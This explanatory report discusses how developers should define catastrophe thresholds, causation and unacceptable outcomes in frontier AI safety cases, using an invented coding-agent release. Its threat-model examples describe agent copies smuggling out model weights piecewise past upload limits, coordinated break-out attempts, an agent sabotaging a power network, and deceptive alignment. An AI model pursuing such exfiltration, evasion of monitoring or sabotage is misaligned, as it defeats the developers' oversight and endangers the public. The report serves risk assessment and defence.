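# Defining unacceptable outcomes in AI safety cases: from "no catastrophe" to concrete threat models

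## What a safety case is and where unacceptable outcomes enter it

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should believe that a system is safe enough to train or deploy in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries where a failure can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces it to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Carmakers and healthcare providers have since taken it up. From about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies began to adapt it to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They focused mainly on catastrophe, meaning devastation on a very large scale, whether people cause it with an AI system's help or the system causes it by itself.

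A company that wants to run a nuclear plant, for example, cannot promise that radioactive material will never escape, because running a reactor always carries some risk of a release. In its safety case, the company therefore names a release as an event to prevent, describes the barriers against it, and argues that the remaining risk is tolerable. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the regulator must approve that argument before it grants a licence to build or operate the plant. Safety in such industries had traditionally meant following set design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, since a company could obey every rule without closely examining whether its plant was safe. Under a safety case, a system is presumed unsafe until the company gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

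Buhl and colleagues identify four parts of a safety case: the objectives a safe system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Defining unacceptable outcomes connects the objectives to the arguments by replacing "safe enough" with a set of events that people can argue about.

### Who writes it and who judges it

In *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), the developer of the AI system writes the safety case, and "evaluators", who might be a regulator or an industry committee, judge it. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds a step between writing and judging, in which a red team looks for flaws in the argument. The red team either returns the case to its writer with comments or passes it to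 a decision-maker, who can also send it back.

So far, mostly insiders have judged safety cases at AI companies. OpenAI published guidelines in September 2026 under which several senior managers review the case for a training run and each can veto the run, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The guidelines extend only as far as reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they leave out both internal and external deployment. The guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Two months later, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, along with safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal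 use to the public.

In 2024, the AI Security Institute said in *Safety cases at AISI* that researchers could not yet write full safety cases for models much more advanced than those available then, because every method for measuring or reducing the risk depended on unresolved scientific questions.

The list of unacceptable outcomes matters more when a company reviews its own safety case. A company that both chooses the list and judges the argument will tend, even in good faith, to list the events it already knows how to rule out.

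### An invented release

The rest of this report uses one example. A developer has trained an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) that writes code and does research. The developer wants to offer it for six months to its own staff and, through an interface, to business customers. The agent's weights, the learned parameters that make up the model, stay on the developer's servers throughout.

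Clymer and colleagues have a term for each part of this. The *AI macrosystem* is everything the developer deploys together, here all the running copies of the agent, the software that monitors them, and the people and procedures around both. The *deployment setting* is whatever the macrosystem interacts with, here the customers, their computer systems, and the developer's own offices. The *deployment window* is the period for which the developer claims the case holds, here six months. The developer would need a new assessment to continue after that.

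The weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can withdraw the agent if something goes wrong, and no customer can retrain a private copy to remove its safeguards. The developer's staff also use the agent, which means some copies will work inside the company that holds the weights, perhaps on AI research.

### The six steps

Clymer and colleagues model their framework on older engineering methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace what follows. It has six steps:

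1. Define the AI macrosystem and the deployment decision. Evaluators need to know what the developer proposes to release and to whom.
2. Specify unacceptable outcomes. The developer replaces "will not cause a catastrophe" with specific events that must not happen, such as the weights leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify deployment assumptions. These are claims that do not depend on how the AI behaves, for example that companies with permission to adapt the model will keep to the terms of service.
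4. Decompose the macrosystem into subsystems small enough to analyse, such as one agent together with the classifier that checks its outputs.
5. Assess subsystem risk. The developer looks for ways in which each subsystem could bring about an unacceptable outcome without real help from the others, and argues that each is unlikely enough.
6. Assess macrosystem risk. The developer does the same for subsystems in combination.

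Step two takes up little space in the paper, but most of the later work depends on it. For example, if step two lists "the weights leave the servers" as an unacceptable outcome, the developer has to justify the assumption in step three that its security would hold against outside thieves, perhaps by hiring auditors to attempt a break-in. Otherwise, the framework doesn't require anyone to raise the subject.

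Step five depends on the list even more directly, because it estimates the chance that any subsystem achieves an unacceptable outcome, which is undefined without the list. A simple model assumes that each of *n* subsystems has an independent probability *p* of achieving such an outcome during the window. The chance that at least one does so is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 0.1% for 10,000 copies of the agent and a *p* of one in ten million. Clymer and colleagues present this model but reject it because the attempts are not independent. A developer who catches one copy trying to smuggle out its weights will tighten controls on all the others. They prefer a model that estimates how likely an attempt is to succeed before the developer catches that attempt or any other. Both models require a definition of success, as does step six, where the worry might be thousands of agents that launch break-outs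 at the same moment so that one gets through.

Testing also starts from the list of unacceptable outcomes. To find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, the developer picks an outcome, works out a strategy for causing it, and designs a safe task that a model must be able to do to carry out the strategy. The developer may then argue that the agent is too weak, too well contained, or too well behaved to cause that outcome. An event that nobody listed gets no test and no probability estimate, and the finished document will look just as complete without it.

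Feakins and colleagues think that this kind of framework begins too late. Clymer and colleagues focus on the decision to deploy, though they remark that developers could adapt the method to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues reply that in aerospace, an engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. The objection matters for step two because a developer who lists "someone builds a biological weapon with the agent's help" before training can still filter dangerous material out of the training data. Once the model exists, the developer can only add safeguards around knowledge the model already has. The six steps do allow an early start, so a developer could draw up the list for the invented release before training and revise it before launch.

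### Why nobody can test "will not cause a catastrophe"

Releasing the agent to see whether it causes a catastrophe would expose the public to the risk being assessed and prove very little. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe in six months would get through a six-month trial without one nine times out of ten. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% per deployment window as a possible limit on acceptable risk. A developer would need about 3,000 windows without a catastrophe to show by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below that limit. If each window lasted six months, this would take 1,500 years, and the agent and the world would have to stay the same throughout.

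Testers need to know what to set up and what to measure, and "catastrophe" specifies neither. The word covers both a terrorist with a pathogen and an AI agent acting alone, which require different experiments and different experts. An outcome such as "a copy of the weights leaves the developer's servers without authorisation" is specific enough to test. Engineers can list the ways out of the servers, attack each one, and measure how often the alarms go off. If the event happens, it happens at a definite time. The claim that it won't happen is still about the future, so no test can settle it conclusively, but evidence can count for or against it.

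A developer who replaces "no catastrophe" with a list of specific events has to defend the link between the list and catastrophe. Proving that none of the listed events will happen rules out catastrophe only if every likely catastrophe would involve at least one of them. Buhl, Hilton and their co-authors at the AI Security Institute count the wording of the top-level claim among the field's open problems.

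### Harm, outcome, threat model and threshold

Discussions of AI risk often run four things together. Here they are for one danger in the invented release:

| Term | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final harm | The deaths, injuries or damage that make an event a catastrophe | A manufactured disease kills thousands of people |
| Unacceptable outcome | A specific event that the developer argues will not happen, or is unlikely enough | Someone builds a biological weapon with the agent's help |
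| Threat model | Who or what brings the outcome about, by which steps and with which resources | A few people with some training in biology pose as a research firm, buy access, and have the agent guide them through the work they cannot do alone |
| Capability threshold | A level of ability at which the developer's policy demands stronger safeguards | The agent can coach a beginner through work that used to need an expert |

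An unacceptable outcome usually comes before the harm, and it can occur without any harm. If a thief copies the agent's weights and never uses them, nobody is harmed, but the developer can no longer withdraw the agent and the safety case has failed. A bill that Anthropic drafted for US lawmakers in 2026 also separates outcomes from harm. As The Business Times reported in *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could block a model that imminently risks a stated amount of death, injury or damage, but only if the threat comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. The death, injury or damage is the final harm, while the three threats are routes to it and much closer to what a developer would list as unacceptable outcomes.

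The literature does not consistently distinguish outcomes from threat models. Clymer and colleagues at one point give "AI system weights won't leave the server" as an example of a threat model, though elsewhere they separate the unacceptable outcome from the strategy that leads to it. Feakins and colleagues match "threat model" with the older engineering term "hazardous event", an event that can cause harm, which is nearer to an outcome. The distinction matters when someone reads the finished case, because one outcome can have many threat models. A developer who shows that amateurs could not build a weapon with the agent has dealt with one threat model, but has not yet addressed trained scientists with a laboratory and money. An evaluator who mistakes that threat model for the outcome will conclude that the case has ruled out the outcome entirely.

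A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, and a model can cross one without anything happening in the world. According to the Greek trade publication InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders proposed in late 2026 that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They would base the limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. Such a limit may be a sensible trigger for extra caution, but it does not describe an event that a safety case could rule out. Buhl and colleagues allow a developer to build its case on thresholds, provided it also explains why a system below them is safe enough to deploy.

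Even specialists can confuse a model's properties with events. The worked example from Feakins and colleagues has two "hazardous events": deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and CBRN capabilities, meaning abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both are properties of a model, but a list of unacceptable outcomes needs events that could happen at a particular time.

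### How to read the diagram

Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers summarise a safety case in goal structuring notation (GSN), a kind of flow chart that links each claim to the claims and evidence that support it. The Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) officially defines the notation. Engineers have long used GSN, and Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in it.

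A *goal* is a claim that needs support, and Clymer and colleagues draw it as a rectangle with a label such as G1. A *strategy*, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how the author breaks a goal into smaller ones. A *solution* refers to a piece of evidence, and Adelard, which makes safety case software, gives the example of a hardware reliability report. Other elements supply background. *Context* fixes the meaning of terms, and a *justification* gives the reason for a choice. Astah's software manual *Model Elements in GSN* describes an *assumption* as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The mark *undeveloped* shows that the author has not yet supplied the argument below that point.

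The first lines of a diagram for the invented release might run as follows, with indentation in place of arrows:

- Goal G0: the agent will not cause a catastrophe during the six months
  - Context: the definition of a catastrophe; the description of the release
  - Strategy: argue over each unacceptable outcome in turn
    - Assumption: nearly every route to a catastrophe passes through a listed outcome
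    - Goal G1: no copy of the weights will leave the servers without authorisation
      - Solution: report of an outside team that tried to extract them
    - Goal G2: nobody will build a biological weapon with the agent's help
      - Undeveloped

The items below each goal give the reasons to believe it, and a reader has to check whether those items are enough when taken together. In this sketch they are not. G2 has no support, so G0 is not yet supported either, however good the evidence for G1. G1 is a sweeping claim that rests on a single report, with no argument that the outside team was as skilled as a real thief or that it tried every way out. Feakins and colleagues find a similar gap in a published template for cyber risk, which gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

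The assumption needs the closest scrutiny because the step from the list of outcomes to the absence of a catastrophe depends entirely on it, and classing it as an assumption leaves it undefended. An evaluator should ask the developer to turn it into a goal, with its own argument and evidence.

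## Deciding how much harm counts as a catastrophe and when an AI system caused it

The top claim in the sketch for the hypothetical release was that the agent will not cause a catastrophe during the six months. Before deriving any outcomes from that claim, the developer has to decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe and when the agent counts as having caused one. If the threshold for harm is high enough, or the test of causation strict enough, the agent could help someone commit a mass killing and the developer could still maintain that its safety case had held.

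### How much harm

Most published definitions set two thresholds, a number of people and a sum of money, and count harm above either one as a catastrophe. Anthropic included thresholds of this kind in its first safety policy in 2023, and Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes and criticises them in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*. Clymer and colleagues also gave a pair of thresholds, but only as an example.

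California later enacted SB 53, in September 2025, which requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, as amended, imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would set nearly the same threshold for catastrophe, according to the summary in *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

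OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the legal figures. OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's law and to serve as the company's public summary under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It combines the EU's "systemic risk" and California's "catastrophic risk" in a single definition.

| Definition | People | Money | Link to the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy (2023), quoted by Kasirzadeh | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | A model directly caused the harm, which would not have occurred without it |
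| Clymer and colleagues (2024) | Thousands of deaths | Billions of dollars | The harm would have been unlikely without the AI systems' direct involvement |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | A model materially contributes, in a single incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | As in California |
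| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 50 or more deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion or more | As in California |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | As in California |

OpenAI's figures are examples of what its definition includes, so smaller harms might also qualify. OpenAI also warns that its Preparedness Framework, its separate policy on severe risks, may define catastrophic risk differently. Someone judging an OpenAI safety case would therefore have to check which of the two documents' definitions of "catastrophe" it uses.

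Suppose a small group uses the agent from the invented release to make a poison gas, then releases the gas in a railway station. It kills 90 people, seriously injures 210 and causes $200 million of damage. This exceeds the thresholds for a catastrophe in California and New York several times over. It falls short of the example threshold given by Clymer and colleagues, and further short of Anthropic's 2023 threshold. A developer using either of those higher thresholds could have promised "no catastrophe", and the attack would not have proved the promise false.

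The low threshold requires the developer to deal with attacks that need less skill and cheaper equipment. People are also most able to carry out these attacks without AI, which makes the agent's part in them harder to establish. A high threshold would let the developer concentrate its experts on the worst cases, such as an engineered pandemic.

But a low threshold is easier to defend for events whose size is mostly luck. Whether gas in a station kills 90 people or 2,000 depends on the ventilation, the time of day and the speed of the ambulances. A developer that relied on a high threshold to exclude this attack would have to argue that the attack would stay small, which it can neither control nor test. It is much better placed to argue that the agent won't help anyone make the gas.

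A developer can also use both thresholds. Clymer and colleagues suggest that more severe catastrophes should ideally have lower limits on acceptable risk, so a safety case could set one threshold at 50 casualties and another, with a lower risk limit, at several thousand deaths.

Small differences in wording also change which events count. If the gas had killed 20 people and seriously injured 280, the attack would still be a catastrophe under California's law, but it would fall below OpenAI's figure, which covers only deaths. Both state laws count damage to intangible property, which could include a destroyed database, but exclude losses in share value. A cyberattack on a stock exchange could therefore wipe out a hundred billion dollars of market value without reaching either law's damage threshold.

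Both laws also require the harm to arise from a "single incident", and California's text does not define an incident. If ten copies of the agent disrupt ten hospitals on the same night and six patients die in each, this could be one incident with 60 deaths or ten incidents with six deaths each. The developer should decide how to count such cases before the release, because afterwards it will have a reason to count them as ten incidents.

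### Where the numbers come from

Kasirzadeh objected in 2024 that nobody had properly justified figures like these, or explained why the threshold should be 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, or hundreds of billions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions. Whoever picks the figures also takes a position on the value of a human life, and a company could argue for a higher death threshold to place its own system in a lower risk class.

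The ratios between the paired thresholds support the complaint. At the lowest reading of each pair, Anthropic's first policy put 1,000 deaths beside $100 billion, or $100 million per death. The example from Clymer and colleagues works out at $1 million per death, and California's threshold at $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. The two halves of a pair need not be equivalent, but a hundredfold spread suggests that the pairs do not follow a shared principle.

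The legal casualty threshold also changed. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier version of SB 53 that set it at more than 100 people. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported that New York's bill also started at 100. Both states later lowered the number to 50 but kept the billion-dollar threshold, which doubled the implied dollar value of a casualty. The enacted California law opens with sixteen findings, none of which explains the choice of 50.

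Since Kasirzadeh wrote, lawmakers and researchers have come to use similar numbers. New York's lawmakers amended their act to bring it closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, and a bill in Congress sets almost the same threshold. A group at Harvard's Belfer Center used the same figures to define a major act of terrorism carried out with AI. Stephen Casper, a member of the group, said in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that they chose these figures because frontier AI laws already use them.

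Agreement on the figure answers part of the objection. A company can't reduce its legal duties in California by arguing for a higher death threshold, although it can still choose a higher one for its own safety case. But the figure still lacks a justification, and each new document that borrows it makes it look better supported than it is.

Kasirzadeh also asked how often anyone should review the thresholds. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to several SB 53 definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but the requirement does not extend to the definition of "catastrophic risk." New York's requirement is broader, because the office that runs its act must publish an annual report from 2028 that includes any recommended changes to the act as a whole.

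Congress has not settled the matter either. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported at the end of November that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had not included a statute. The latest plan for the FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one. If it passes, 50 people could become a minimum standard, and a state could still choose a lower number.

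### When the agent is the cause

Clymer and colleagues consider an AI macrosystem the cause of a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of its AI systems. The test also covers AI systems that originate from the macrosystem, including a stolen copy of the agent on a thief's computers.

This is looser than Anthropic's wording of 2023, under which the harm had to be something that "wouldn't have occurred" without the model. Hardly any attack would meet that condition if people took it literally, since the attackers might always have managed by themselves. "Unlikely" avoids the problem but creates another, which some invented figures make visible:

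- A group of beginners has a 5% chance of making the gas alone and an 80% chance with the agent. If they succeed, the agent caused the catastrophe, because success was unlikely without it.
- A group of trained chemists has a 60% chance alone and a 90% chance with the agent. If they succeed, the agent did not cause the catastrophe, because they would probably have succeeded anyway.

The agent raised the chemists' chances by 30 percentage points, yet a developer could ignore them in a safety case built on this test. Under the test, the developer is responsible for less harm when the attackers are more capable to begin with.

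Under SB 53, it is enough that the model "materially contributes" to the harm. Nobody has to establish what would have happened without the model, and help that took the chemists from 60% to 90% would very probably qualify. But the law does not define "materially". Surely finding out why a reaction keeps failing is material and correcting the spelling in the group's emails is not, but finding a supplier who asks no questions could go either way. A developer that borrows the phrase should say how it classifies such cases.

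New York's earlier bill had a test that was harder to meet, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Most of the risks that a safety case is meant to address might have failed that test, because few releases make a massacre probable, even if they contribute to one. The amended act uses California's wording instead, but preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

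That right matters in a lawsuit but has little place in a safety case. A court decides after the event who is responsible, and the people who released the gas are plainly to blame. The evaluator of a safety case has to decide beforehand whether to allow the agent's release. A developer that knows murderers will try to use its agent can't ignore this just because they would be to blame.

SB 53 has three exclusions, and New York's act repeats them:

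- Information that the model gives out, if the same information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots).
- Lawful activity of the federal government.
- Harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute.

Developers are most likely to rely on the first exception, which is narrower than it looks. It covers only information, so it doesn't apply when an agent does part of the work itself, for example by writing the control software for laboratory equipment. It also doesn't count other foundation models as a public source, so a developer can point to a textbook but not to a competitor's chatbot that would have given the same answer.

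In the summary of the FRONTIER Act, the help that counts is "assistance not otherwise publicly available". Whether a model's help counts would then depend largely on whether the same help is considered public when a competitor's freely downloadable model provides it.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total chance of a catastrophe in which the agent is involved. Marginal risk is only what the agent adds, and its size depends on the baseline the developer chooses. Suppose the chance of a successful gas attack during the six months is 1% if nobody has a foundation model, 4% with the models competitors already sell, and 5% once the developer also releases the agent. AI has then added four percentage points compared with a world without foundation models, but the agent has added only one compared with the world just before its release.

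California's exclusion for public information and one of OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons both suggest the comparison without foundation models. Under that threshold, OpenAI measures a model's help to beginners against the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were widely used. A fixed date keeps the comparison from growing more lenient each time somebody releases a stronger model.

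Anthropic took a different course in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a detailed and unsympathetic review by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic will publish Risk Reports every three to six months. These are meant to be candid about the whole risk, including cases where a model poses absolute risk but adds little to the risk competitors have already created.

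Anthropic follows another rule when deciding what to release. The company argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, the world could end up less safe. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will therefore keep pace with its competitors even where a release would be unsafe. It commits to more only if it is in the lead, and it plans at least to match any strong safety measures that competitors adopt. Anthropic thus reports absolute risk but acts largely on marginal risk. Being in the lead matters under this approach because the leading company's release gives people abilities they could not get elsewhere.

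There is a good case for using marginal risk, because it is the only part of the risk that the developer's decision can change. If the gas attack is 4% likely whatever the developer does, holding the agent back can remove at most one percentage point, and customers lose all the useful work it would have done. Absolute risk can also count against a system for how dangerous the world already is. An agent that only translated documents would be "involved" in some terrorist plots, as telephones are. And if the most careful company withdraws, less careful ones may take its customers.

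This reasoning becomes a problem when several developers use it. Imagine five companies with equally capable agents, which together raise the chance of an attack from 1% to 6%. If any one company withdrew, attackers would switch to one of the other four agents, and the chance would remain 6%. Every company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of about zero. No safety case includes the five percentage points they have added together, and evaluators approve all five releases. The test from Clymer and colleagues has the same gap, because attackers would have four substitutes for any one agent, so the attack would have been likely without it.

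A marginal claim can also become false when competitors' products change. If the other companies improve their safeguards two months into the deployment window, attackers will move to the agent that still helps them, and its marginal risk will rise even though the agent itself hasn't changed. The developer would have to monitor its competitors throughout the six months and reopen its safety case whenever one of them became safer.

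Comparing a system's risk with that of its competitors is therefore a poor basis for calling it safe, though it may still be a reason to release it. A decision-maker who approves the agent because others are just as dangerous should record that as a judgement about competition, alongside the unsuccessful safety case. thezvi worries about the same company making both the judgement about safety and the one about competition, because a company can always produce a safety case that convinces itself if the release matters enough to it.

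### Several models and long chains of causes

The case of the five companies is one version of a problem Kasirzadeh described in 2024, in which a family of models might together exceed the threshold for catastrophic risk while each model stays below it. She wrote that this might happen if attackers combine models that are each safe when tested separately, or if automation spreads through many parts of society until the accumulated effect is catastrophic, even though no single system's effect would be.

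Later definitions partly cover the first situation. If attackers use the agent for half of a plan and a competitor's model for the other half, the agent has still materially contributed under SB 53. Testing has been slower to change. A developer normally tests its own model, and the framework from Clymer and colleagues examines interactions inside one macrosystem, so competitors' models enter the safety case only if the developer includes them in its description of the deployment setting. OpenAI acknowledges a related difficulty, that people may later build software that makes a model more capable, and it treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world. None of the definitions in the table adds together the risks that build up across many developers.

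Kasirzadeh also objected that "directly caused" leaves out indirect causes, such as an international arms race that new models set off, or misinformation that gradually destroys trust in democratic institutions. "Materially contributes" is an improvement because a contributing cause now counts. But the state laws still require a single incident and limit the kinds of conduct that qualify, so an arms race or a slow loss of trust falls outside them. OpenAI's framework extends to influence operations and election interference. The company calls its approach to these risks exploratory and expects to handle many of them by monitoring after release.

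Kasirzadeh suggested simulating long causal chains but conceded that predicting indirect effects is enormously complex. For a single release, it looks nearly impossible. No experiment could show how much six months of the invented agent would add to an arms race, so a developer asked to estimate this could only speculate. A developer can reasonably leave such harms out of a safety case, provided that the document says so. Otherwise, readers will think "safe enough to deploy" covers harms that nobody examined, and governments, which are better placed to deal with an arms race, may assume that the developer has already done so.

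### Both choices for the invented release

The developer could define a catastrophe as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident. Harms would belong to the same incident if they came from one plan or one fault. The agent would cause a catastrophe if it, a copy of it, or a system built from it materially contributed, compared with a world in which the people involved had no foundation model. A separate threshold of 1,000 deaths would have a stricter limit on risk.

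Here is how some cases come out:

- The group in the railway station got its method from the agent, step by step. This counts, and it would count even if a competitor's model offered the same steps.
- The agent gave the group nothing beyond what is in a standard chemistry textbook. This does not count.
- A copy of the agent, acting on its own, shuts down a power network and 70 people die. This counts, and the choice between absolute and marginal risk hardly matters, because without the agent there would have been no attack.
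- Ten copies disrupt ten hospitals through the same flaw in their instructions, and 60 patients die in total. This counts as one incident.
- The developer's staff use the agent to design a new model, and that model later helps someone to build a weapon. "A system built from it" is ambiguous here, since the new model may contain none of the agent's weights. The developer should exclude the case and require a separate safety case for the new model.
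- The release prompts a competitor to hurry out a dangerous system of its own. This does not count, and the developer lists it among the harms that the safety case does not address.

The developer can also give whoever makes the final decision an estimate of marginal risk relative to competitors' current products. The argument for the top claim does not use that estimate, because the claim has to hold whatever competitors do.

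## Breaking "no catastrophe" into specific outcomes

The developer of the invented release has defined catastrophe, but it still needs a list of earlier events that it can test for. It can work downwards, splitting "the agent will not cause a catastrophe" into narrower claims until each concerns a single event. It can also work upwards from the agent and its surroundings, looking for things that could go wrong and tracing the harm each might do. The developer should probably do both. Splitting the claim is quick but mostly finds dangers people already worry about. Searching the system takes far longer and turns up many trivial problems, but it occasionally finds a danger nobody had thought of.

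### Splitting the top claim

Clymer and colleagues work downwards. They split the claim that the macrosystem won't cause a catastrophe into claims about particular events, and they label one of these G02: "All AI system weights will remain on lab servers." They then split G02 by whether AI systems take part in removing the weights. Partly in paraphrase, this piece of the argument looks like this:

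- Top claim: the AI macrosystem will not cause a catastrophe
  - AI systems will not develop weapons of mass destruction
  - G02: all AI system weights will remain on lab servers
    - G07: external actors will not steal the weights without meaningful assistance from AI systems
    - AI systems will not remove the weights themselves or meaningfully help anyone else to do so

The two branches under G02 are separate because they need different evidence, even though weights on a stranger's computer are equally dangerous whoever put them there. G07 depends only on how skilled the thieves are and how good the developer's security is, so the developer can deal with it in step three of the framework. The branch about AI systems depends on what the models can do and how they behave, which the developer examines in steps four to six.

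The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* similarly advises breaking down the top claim until it reaches subclaims "for which evidence can be provided". It also lets authors start from evidence they already have and arrange it to support the top claim. This is risky for an AI developer, because its list of outcomes may end up matching the tests it already runs instead of the dangers.

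A split is sound only if the parent claim has to be true whenever all its subclaims are. One way to check is to suppose that the subclaims are true and try to invent a story in which the parent is false anyway. G02 has some trouble here:

- An employee copies the weights onto a disk and sells it. The employee is not an external actor and had no help from an AI system.
- An engineer publishes the weights by mistake, in a batch of other files. Nobody stole anything.
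- An outside thief gets meaningful help from a competitor's chatbot. Clymer and colleagues use "AI systems" for AI software in general, so G07 leaves this theft to the other branch. But steps four to six examine only the developer's own systems, and nobody ends up looking at it.

Theft using a competitor's chatbot matters more than it did when the paper came out in 2024, because anyone can now buy access to a capable coding model.

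For the invented release, the developer could split the claim by whether its own agent takes part. One subclaim would be that nobody inside or outside the company will remove the weights, deliberately or accidentally, without meaningful help from the agent. The other would be that the agent will neither remove the weights nor meaningfully help anyone else do so. Together, the subclaims cover every removal, provided the security team and the team testing the agent agree on what counts as "meaningful" help. If they don't, there could be a theft that neither team has covered.

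Stating the subclaims does not show that the developer can defend either one, and the stakes are high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that thieves could obtain a model without any of its safeguards, though no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

### Searching the system for hazards

Engineers call the upward search "hazard analysis". Feakins and colleagues use definitions from an international standard, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Three established methods of hazard analysis start from different features of a system, so they tend to find different hazards.

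*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), on which Clymer and colleagues modelled their framework, starts from components and the ways each can fail. Here is one row for the invented release, turned on its side:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | The classifier that checks the agent's answers before customers see them |
| Failure mode | The classifier runs out of time and lets answers through unchecked |
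| Cause | Far more requests than usual, perhaps because an attacker sends them on purpose |
| Immediate effect | Customers receive unchecked answers for several minutes |
| Effect on the whole release | A customer obtains the missing steps for making a pathogen |
| Existing protection | Engineers review a log of unchecked answers every morning |
| Change | The software holds every answer back until the check is complete |

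The row ends at an outcome the developer had already identified, in which someone builds a biological weapon with the agent's help. But it adds a route to that outcome that does not depend on how well the agent refuses dangerous requests. The existing protection would also detect the problem up to a day too late.

FMEA considers one failure at a time, so it tends to miss accidents caused by several parts in combination. It also requires dividing the system into parts with known ways of failing. Nobody can usefully do this for a neural network, so the agent goes into the table as a single component that could fail in almost any way.

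The hazard and operability study (*HAZOP*) comes from the chemical industry. A team picks something that flows through the system and applies a fixed set of guide words to it, such as "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "reverse" and "late". Each combination describes a possible deviation from the design, and the team asks what could cause it and what its consequences would be.

Suppose the team looks at the files that the agent uploads from the developer's research network to an outside storage service. "No" is harmless, because a missing file only delays somebody's work. "As well as" is more interesting:

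- Deviation: the agent uploads the results somebody asked for, and part of the model's weights with them.
- Causes: copies of the agent that do AI research can read the weights, and the upload tool accepts any file.
- Consequence: the weights leave in pieces.
- Existing protection: a limit of one gigabyte per copy per day.
- Change: one limit for all copies together, and no access to the weights for copies that can upload files.

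Under the existing limit, 500 copies could still send out all the weights in two days if the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. Guide words are useful because a team has to apply each one, such as "as well as", to every flow, including those nobody would have picked out as dangerous. The team still needs enough knowledge to see why an answer matters, and a large system has many flows to check.

*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) starts from control. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it because accidents can happen when every component does exactly what its designers intended. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what, with commands running one way and information coming back the other. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the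 wrong moment, or to stop it too soon or keep it up too long. The last step is to explain how that could come about. One branch for the invented release might be:

- Loss: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries
  - Hazard: copies of the agent go on acting on customers' systems after they have begun to do damage
    - Command: the duty engineer suspends all copies
      - Unsafe control action: the engineer does not give the command when copies start changing settings at several power companies
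        - Scenario: the monitoring software reports on each customer separately, and every report contains one irregularity too small to set off an alarm

Nothing has broken in this scenario, so an FMEA table might have no row for it. The branch also adds a new outcome for the developer to consider, in which copies of the agent keep acting on customers' systems after the developer's own rules call for a shutdown.

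A thorough search could easily produce 200 entries, far too many for a list of outcomes. The developer has to trace each entry to the outcome it could cause. Most will lead to an outcome already on the list and become threat models under it, as the classifier and the uploads do. A few will require adding a new outcome. Others could never reach the threshold for a catastrophe, and the developer can record the reason and set them aside.

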